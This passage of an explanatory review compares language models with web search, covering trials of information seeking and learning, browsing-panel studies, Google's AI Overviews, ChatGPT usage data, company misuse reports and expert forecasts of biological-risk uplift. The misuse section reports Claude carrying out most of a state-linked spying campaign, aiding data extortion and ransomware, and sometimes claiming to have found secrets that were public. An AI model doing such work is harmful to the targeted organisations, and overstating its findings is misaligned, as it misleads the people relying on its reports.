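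Nobody who received a wrong answer sent another query to check it. The GPT-3.5 and search groups rated their information equally reliable, but the GPT-3.5 group enjoyed the task more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for the search group.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues tried warning users about doubtful figures. Some participants saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard choice, 53% of them were right, compared with 26% of those who saw no highlighting. When green highlights were added for more probable figures, 58% were right. The warnings worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. However, the researchers had set up the tool to supply correct figures after the first query, so the experiment doesn't show that asking again would usually correct the error.

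### Learning about a subject

Getting an answer quickly may leave people with a poorer understanding of the subject. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. People who learned from a model's summary reported shallower knowledge than people who learned from web search, even when the summary included live links. Melumad and Yun argue that this difference can arise even when both groups see the same core facts, because searchers have to find sources and fit them together themselves.

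If Melumad and Yun are right, a model saves people some of the work that they would have learned from. Searchers may overrate how deeply they have learned, since Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching raises people's ratings of their own knowledge. But Melumad and Yun's evidence for shallower learning includes automated analysis of the depth of what people had learned, as well as self-reports.

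A much smaller study found little difference between ChatGPT and Google. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 university students spent up to ten minutes learning how the internet works and another ten learning how the power grid works. Each student used ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other, and wrote an essay on each topic before and after studying it. Two teachers marked the essays without knowing which tool the student had used.

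The essays improved with both tools, and their overall scores did not differ significantly. Of the seven measures, only accuracy differed significantly, at 4.08 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.60 with Google. That is weak evidence, because at least one of seven independent measures would show such a difference by chance about 30% of the time. With only 20 students, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in depth, so it doesn't contradict Melumad and Yun.

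*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model answering from memory with one that could search. Forty pairs of students each researched four topics, including air pollution and Romantic music, using a different tool for each topic. The students then wrote reports individually, and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the reports for richness, meaning how much relevant and specific information they contained.

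| Tool | Richness (out of 7) | Average time spent researching together |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.56 | 16.1 min |
| Search results shown in the pair's chat | 4.48 | 17.5 min |
| Model answering from memory | 4.21 | 19.3 min |
| Model with search | 4.24 | 20.5 min |

Adding search to the model's stored knowledge made almost no difference to the reports. The limit on answer length may explain this, since it restricted how much detail either model could give. Students with access to web pages could also copy more. About 39% of the short text sequences in the Google reports appeared in another pair's report on the same topic, compared with under 1% when the model answered from memory. Students had ten minutes to write at least 500 words, and copying was an easy way to make a report richer, so the report scores are a poor measure of what they learned.

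Search made more difference to how students judged the answers. They rated the answers from the model with search as more complete, and 30 of the 80 students complained that the model without search gave no sources or left them unsure what to believe.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) also found the two methods about equal. Across randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to a model improved political knowledge about as much as searching did. Searching often misled people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they were checking a particular news article rather than researching political issues.

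### When models save time

People using GPT-3.5 chose a car in about half the time it took people using a search engine, but the other trials don't show a general time saving.

| Task | Search or usual resources | With a model | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a car | 3.4 min | 1.6 min | Similar, except when the model erred |
| Diagnosis by doctors | 9.4 min | 8.7 min | Similar |
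| Managing patients | – | 2 min longer | Better |
| Rheumatology diagnosis by students | 4.8 min | 8.4 min | Much better |

The doctors' diagnosis times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Divekar and colleagues also found no significant difference in how long their students spent learning or writing.

GPT-3.5 could answer the car question in one reply, but a difficult medical case gives the user more to consider. A model that lists further possibilities can improve the user's work but also make it take longer. Some of the improvement in the management and rheumatology trials may have come from the extra time. A trial could check this by requiring both groups to spend the same time on each case.

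In Gong and colleagues' study, students reported that the models required less effort than Google and left them feeling less rushed, even though they spent three or four minutes longer on the research. They spent some of that time waiting for the model with search and answering its questions about what they wanted. A person may therefore prefer a model because it makes research easier, even when it isn't faster.

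### One manual and three sizes of model

Most of these trials changed both the model and the available information. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, came closest to keeping the information fixed. They asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual and paid a bonus for correct answers. Everyone could open the manual or question an assistant that retrieved five passages from it for each query. The assistant used a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, depending on the group, but every group had the same retrieval software.

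People with the smallest model did significantly worse than the others. The groups using the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did not differ significantly (p = 0.35).

All three groups also outscored their own assistant when it received each question once without a person's help. In the trials by Bean and colleagues and, among doctors, by Goh and colleagues, the assistant alone outscored the people using it. Froma and colleagues' participants could split up a question, add context or look in the manual, and they used the assistant together with the manual for about a quarter of the answers. People may improve a model's results when they can check its answers against a document and worsen them when they have to rely on their own judgment, but the trials differ in too many other ways to establish this.

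Having the manual available didn't prevent every error. In one question, participants had to work out how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, and many participants didn't notice that turning around takes only half a circle.

Model size affects both stored knowledge and reading skill, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models, so these results don't show that stored knowledge stops mattering at 8 billion parameters. The group with the smallest model may have done badly because that model lacked the aviation knowledge needed to interpret the passages, or because its reading skill was poor. The three models also came from different releases of Llama, so they may have differed in training as well as size.

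Froma and colleagues had checked that the models generally couldn't answer the questions from memory, so more stored knowledge could help only by providing background. Retrieval wasn't completely fixed, because people who reworded a question could receive different passages. No group worked with the manual alone, so the trial can't show how much any of the assistants added to what people could have found by reading it themselves.

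## Observed use and case reports

In a trial, researchers decide which tools people may use. Outside trials, most people can choose between a search engine and a language model, and records of their choices show how often they use one in place of the other. These records cover many more people than trials do but rarely show whether anyone got the right answer.

### Searching after taking up a chatbot

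Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied the desktop browsing of a panel of Americans in 2022 and 2023. They counted the 2,041 people who visited a chatbot in three consecutive weeks as adopters. They compared early adopters with later ones and left out people who never adopted, who may differ from adopters in many ways. They also adjusted for changes in each person's use of email, shopping and news sites, so that a busy month online wouldn't look like an effect of the chatbot.

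After adoption, people briefly searched more, then searched as much as before until around week 20, when they began to search less.

| Type of search | Weekly average before adoption | Change from week 20 | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% |
| Containing a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Long searches | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| Only the name of a website | 0.8 | −0.2* | −30% |

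The asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance. Padilla and colleagues interpret the five-month delay as the time people needed to learn what chatbots were good for. The delay also makes some other explanations less likely. A new job, for example, might lead someone to adopt a chatbot and search less, but it would probably change their searching straight away.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction, since the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to 43%. Padilla and colleagues also say that searches for a website's name did not decline, but the estimated fall in these searches is 30%, so the data can't show that they held steady while other searches fell. Steady numbers would make sense because chatbots then offered few links.

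The same caution applies to the other measures that showed no clear change. Total browsing, visits to the 500 most popular websites and visits to Wikipedia did not fall significantly, but the interval for Wikipedia runs from a fall of 88% to a rise of 72%, which is too wide to show much about how visits changed. Visits to the least popular sites fell by 42%. There were about 4.5 million of these sites, and together they received a quarter of all traffic. They are the sites most likely to hold long-tail facts, but Padilla and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had stopped visiting good specialist sites or poor ones.

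The study's early date makes it more useful for judging stored knowledge. Most chatbots then couldn't search and answered from their weights, though some of the adopters used Bing Chat, which could search. The fall in searches is therefore evidence that people will accept answers from stored knowledge in place of some searches, even from models that made many errors.

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same company's panel, followed 4,394 people who adopted a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searches rose briefly around the time of adoption, and people visited a wider range of websites for at least 12 weeks. These results are compatible with the fall that Padilla and colleagues found, because that fall did not appear until week 20 and *Beyond Search* followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption.

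Both studies also define adoption by three weeks of continuous use, a definition that tends to pick out periods when people are busy at their computers. Someone who begins planning a house move may start using a chatbot, search more and visit more websites, all because of the move. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect such changes in people's activities.

Browsing records from 308 Chrome users in 2025 show that, even among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of sessions included one. Most of the other sessions included a search engine. When the same person used both tools in a session, they visited about two more websites than in a session of similar length with search alone. People seem to have used chatbots alongside search for larger tasks, while search remained the usual way to find a page.

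### Hiding Google's summaries

Google calls the model-written summaries above many of its results AI Overviews. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of these summaries by randomly assigning whether people could see them. Simply comparing searches with and without a summary would be a poor test, because Google chooses which searches get one. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome and asked them to install an extension for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension changed nothing. For another 374, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

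The table gives the revised results from June 2026, as reported by PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication. The results cover only searches for which Google produced a summary.

| Outcome | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

The groups behaved alike on searches where Google produced no summary, as expected if the extension had no other effect. Google produced summaries for about 41% of searches, so showing them reduced clicks to outside websites by roughly one for every ten searches overall. Almost all of this reduction came from summaries at the top of the page.

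This is strong evidence that many people who would have opened a page read the summary instead. They didn't search more often to compensate. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of clicks, so few people seem to have checked the summary against its sources.

But the experiment can't show whether the summaries left people better informed, because nobody checked what they had learned. People in both groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The summaries may have made little difference, or they may have saved a few seconds per search that nobody remembered two weeks later. Ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. In the trial of people choosing cars, the model sometimes made mistakes, but its users rated it as reliable as a search engine. The experiment doesn't test stored knowledge either, because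 Google's summaries draw on web pages.

The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool, for every search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or worked around it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale than the control group did. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left by then, so the group as a whole may have disliked it even more. People who accept a summary above their search results don't necessarily want a chatbot to replace the results.

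At the rate in this experiment, an internet-only control group would see model-written summaries on about four in ten searches unless researchers blocked them.

### What people ask chatbots for

The browsing panels recorded visits to chatbots but not what people typed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had access to the messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* because most of the team worked at OpenAI. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025 and used language models to classify the messages so that no person had to read them.

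Chatterji and colleagues separated seeking information from practical guidance. Asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as seeking information because the answer is the same for everyone, while asking for a training plan counts as guidance because the answer depends on the runner. They call information seeking a very close substitute for web search. Its share of ChatGPT messages rose from 14% to 24% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, while writing fell from 36% to 24% and practical guidance stayed at about 29%.

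ChatGPT's daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Based on these totals and the shares above, information seeking grew about tenfold, from 63 million messages a day to 630 million, and writing messages nearly quadrupled even though their share fell.

The share of chatbot use that counts as looking things up depends heavily on the definition. Gholami and colleagues sorted their participants' conversations differently and got very different figures.

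| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Looking up a fact | 3% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Seeking information | 24% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Asking for information or advice of any kind | 49% |
| Gholami and colleagues | Explanations, summaries, facts and advice | 67% |

The 3% figure comes from a small group of Chrome users and may not hold more widely. Explanations made up about 40% of the same group's conversations. If that is typical, chatbots have taken over more of the work of understanding search results than of the simple lookups that search engines do well. Explanations rely on reasoning and clear writing as well as stored knowledge, and a count of messages can't separate the three.

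Guidance, writing and information seeking are still the most common uses of ChatGPT in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, while images and other media have risen to 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's first-quarter update lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks at work. OpenAI's running data exclude business accounts and its coding agent, so they probably understate professional use. ChatGPT could also search the web by then, so a request for information no longer means that the model answered from its weights.

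None of these figures shows that chatbots make people more capable or better informed. People may prefer a chatbot because it is quicker or more pleasant to use, or because it saves them from choosing between search results. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used a model were worse at naming relevant medical conditions than people who used their normal sources.

### Case reports of misuse

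AI companies also look for criminals and spies among their users, and publish some of what they find. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described accounts they linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The users had looked up public information, translated documents and corrected code. OpenAI said GPT-4 offered only limited gains for cyberattacks beyond what people could already do with public tools that don't use AI. Microsoft said it had not yet seen particularly novel attack methods.

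OpenAI's conclusion had changed little by October 2025, when it said that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. Anthropic reported larger effects that year. In August it said that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Another had sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and seemed unable to build its harder parts without Claude. In November Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work.

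The spying case is weak evidence for the value of stored knowledge. The attackers relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, and Claude contributed mainly by running them quickly with little supervision. It also sometimes claimed to have found secrets that turned out to be public. The ransomware seller is a better example of a model supplying something the user lacked, though what Claude supplied may have been programming skill as much as remembered facts. Anthropic inferred from the conversations that the seller depended on Claude, but it couldn't observe whether the same person would have managed with a search engine, a programming forum or a hired programmer.

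The apparent size of a model's benefit can depend on what it is compared with. Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* said that 54% of people clicked on links in fraudulent emails that AI had produced automatically, compared with 12% for standard ones. A 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues found the same two percentages, but it also tested emails written by human experts, and 54% of people clicked on links in those too. The model could still write such emails far more cheaply, which matters to someone who wants to send thousands.

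In the best-known individual case, a soldier blew up a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 and died. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said the model's responses contained information already publicly available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows how much the model helped. OpenAI's reply shows at most that a searcher could have found the same information, not whether this man would have found it or how long it would have taken him. He also belonged to the army's special forces, so he may have needed less help than most people. A case report describes what someone did with a model but not what they would have done with the web alone, so it can't show how much the model added.

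A large collection of cases would not solve this problem, because companies can report only the misuse they detect. Someone who asks a series of innocent-looking questions is harder to catch than someone who states a plan, and a developer can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The cases may therefore overrepresent careless users, who could also be the ones with the most to gain from a model's help. A rise in reported cases could mean that misuse has increased, that detection has improved, or that more people use chatbots.

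The companies are also reporting on their own products. A developer accused of helping a bomber has a reason to stress that the information was public, while one that has caught a spy has a reason to stress how serious the operation was, since this makes its detection look good and its model look powerful. Outsiders usually can't check either claim because the conversations stay private. An independent reviewer with access to them could at least test whether the model's answers were easy to find by searching.

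## Expert forecasts set against the results

Much of the argument over weapons has rested on expert opinion, which is easier to check when experts give numerical forecasts before the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected two sets of such forecasts. The earlier set concerns test scores, and the later one concerns the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

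### Predictions for the laboratory trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Before seeing any results, the respondents estimated what share of novices in each group would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

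| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models | Expected gain, in points | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The last two columns come from subtracting and dividing the medians, so they only approximate what a typical forecaster expected. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

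The superforecasters came closest to the actual results and the virologists did worst, although the virologists knew the most about the work. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this ranking. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant, and when they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the ranking held in only a little over three quarters of the samples.

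All 77 people were also forecasting the same trial, so their errors count as one surprising result rather than 77 independent ones. If the trial's tasks were unusually hard, or eight weeks was too short, they would all have been wrong for the same reason.

### Errors about the web and errors about the model

A forecast for people with models can be too high because the forecaster overrates what novices can do with the web, or because they overrate what models add. The two errors sum to the total:

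forecast with models − result with models = (forecast with web − result with web) + (expected gain − measured gain)

| Forecasters | Total error | Error about the web | Error about the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 21.8 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| Superforecasters | 10.8 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Virologists | 34.8 | 23.4 | 11.4 |

Three quarters of the whole panel's forecasting error came from predictions about the models, while two thirds of the virologists' error came from predictions about the web. The virologists expected nearly a third of novices to finish using only a browser, but one in fifteen did.

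So few people finished that some of these errors could be due to chance. If the true success rate with the web were 12%, as the panel expected, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain the error in the panel's other forecast. If the true rate were 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. At the 16% the superforecasters expected, this would happen about 0.4% of the time.

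The trial didn't rule out the panel's forecast of the *ratio* between success rates with and without a model. The panel expected models to multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the 95% confidence interval that Hong and colleagues give for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The trial showed that far fewer than a quarter of novices could finish with a model's help, but models could still have doubled a very small chance of success. When Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' forecasts imply almost exactly the same ratio, so the group with the worst forecasts of success rates may have had the best idea of the proportional gain, though with only 17 virologists the match may be luck.

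The researchers who ran the trial were surprised too. To decide how many participants they needed, they had assumed success rates for each task.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Assumed gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 5 |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 27 |
| Producing virus | 42% | 63% | 21 |

These planning assumptions, which aren't quite forecasts, reflect a common intuition that a chatbot should help most with work on sequences and least with work that depends on manual skill. The results pointed the other way. People with models did 13.5 points better at growing cells than people without them, but a slightly smaller share finished assembling DNA. Neither difference was statistically significant in the full sample.

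Hong and colleagues also write that people with only the web did much better at growing cells than anticipated. Their own planning estimate was close to the actual success rate of 55.3%, so they must be comparing the result with the usual belief that novices need a mentor to learn sterile technique.

Hong and colleagues cite a study by DellaVigna and Vivalt of 100 social science projects, which found that forecasters on average expect larger effects than experiments show. The panel's error about the models may come partly from this tendency and partly from beliefs about AI.

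### How the result changed estimates of risk

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The change was smaller than it sounds. By Parry and colleagues' own count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although their summary says most revised down. Their figures for the first-round median also conflict. The main text gives 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, while a footnote implies 0.2%, a difference as large as the fall itself. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial were most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, and eight left their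 estimates unchanged.

Forecasts of novices' success changed much more. The panel had expected 27% of people with models to finish in 2025, but it now expected 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

It can be reasonable to revise one forecast heavily and the other hardly at all. An outbreak can start with an accident in a professional laboratory, with no novice or chatbot involved. A deliberate outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause it and can get the materials, which the trial supplied.

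Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 had more alarming results. If 25% of people with models finished and 5% of those without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants finished the core tasks, it was 1.3%. The forecasters therefore treated practical success in the laboratory as a sign of danger, though they expected risk to grow much more slowly than success.

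The forecasters also agreed more in the second survey than in the first. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, and people who see a group's answers may move their own closer to the middle even if they have learned nothing.

These risk estimates are almost impossible to score, unlike the forecasts of the trial. At 0.3% a year, such an outbreak would happen about once every 333 years. Even at 1.5% a year, the chance of a decade without one would be 86%.

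### Test scores that came early

In the Institute's earlier survey, the experts erred in the opposite direction on the one result that can be scored. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

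The survey described thirteen things that models might become able to do. For one of them, participants forecast when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and most said after 2030. Researchers at the Institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 could match a team of top virologists in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The Institute thinks models had probably also passed a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats.

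The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. If a model matched the top team of virologists, the estimate rose to 1.5%. If models enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it dropped to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

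Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast implied that o3's score would raise their estimate to 1.5%. But when the Institute surveyed its second panel, after publishing that score, the median was again 0.3%. The panels weren't the same people, and the second question also counted outbreaks that were merely very expensive, which should have raised the estimate if anything. A more likely explanation is that people asked to imagine a model beating top virologists probably also imagine everything they expect to come with it, such as novices succeeding in laboratories. The score arrived without those other developments, so it was weaker evidence of danger. For the same reason, a trial that found a fivefold uplift might not move estimates to 0.7%.

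### Why the two errors point in opposite directions

Experts thus underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help novices in the laboratory. The first error may have led to the second. By the time people forecast the trial, o3's score was public, and anyone it had surprised might well have assumed that models would also be helpful in the laboratory. Neither survey tested this explanation.

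Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who also worked on the 2025 survey, discussed the result in a February 2026 post for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He thinks the result suggests that current models pose less biological risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. But he warns against treating trials as conclusive. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and many participants may be slow to learn. Other companies may also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. A trial could therefore understate the effect the same model would have in the world a year later.

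Righetti presents this as one hypothesis among several and says nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate real effects. The test results Zhang and colleagues collected fit his concern, since models working alone often beat the novices who used them. Hong and colleagues point out that the tests are written by experts, who phrase the questions in technical terms. An expert can also notice a bad answer and ask a sharper question, while a novice may not be able to do either.

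The trial's own data give the slow-learner explanation less support. If participants had mainly lacked practice, those with more prior experience of language models should have gained more from them, but Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the cell-growing task (p = 0.12). Participants also found the models less useful as the weeks passed, when practice should have made them more useful. Neither finding is conclusive, because the trial was too small to detect most differences between subgroups, and eight weeks may be too short to learn to use a model well.

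The models also made mistakes that practice would not have prevented. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, said models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding novices back.

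If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help novices more, even if novices get no better at using them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models, so the panel's 7% forecast for a 2026 repeat looks rather cautious. However, correct advice about fragments removes only one obstacle, and the novice still has to carry out the work.

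### What forecasts can be used for

Forecasts cost much less than trials. Righetti says the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. When no trial exists, a policymaker may have little else to rely on, and the superforecasters' 8% for the internet-only group shows that a forecast can be close to the actual result.

But forecasts don't measure uplift. A panel that expects a gain of 15 points is reporting its beliefs about models and the web, and both sets of beliefs may be wrong. Neither survey included a separate question about stored knowledge.

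Forecasts are most useful for exposing assumptions that would otherwise go unnoticed, especially about what people can already do with Google. Righetti says novices' ability without models had been a major point of disagreement, and he counts a measured baseline among the trial's main benefits. Anyone who dismisses a model because "it's all on the web anyway" is relying on an estimate of that baseline, usually without stating it. If a future trial found that 20% of novices with a model completed the core sequence, someone who shared the virologists' belief that 30% could do it with the web would conclude that the model had made people worse. Compared with the 6.6% who actually did it with the web, the same result would mean that the model had roughly tripled their chance of success.
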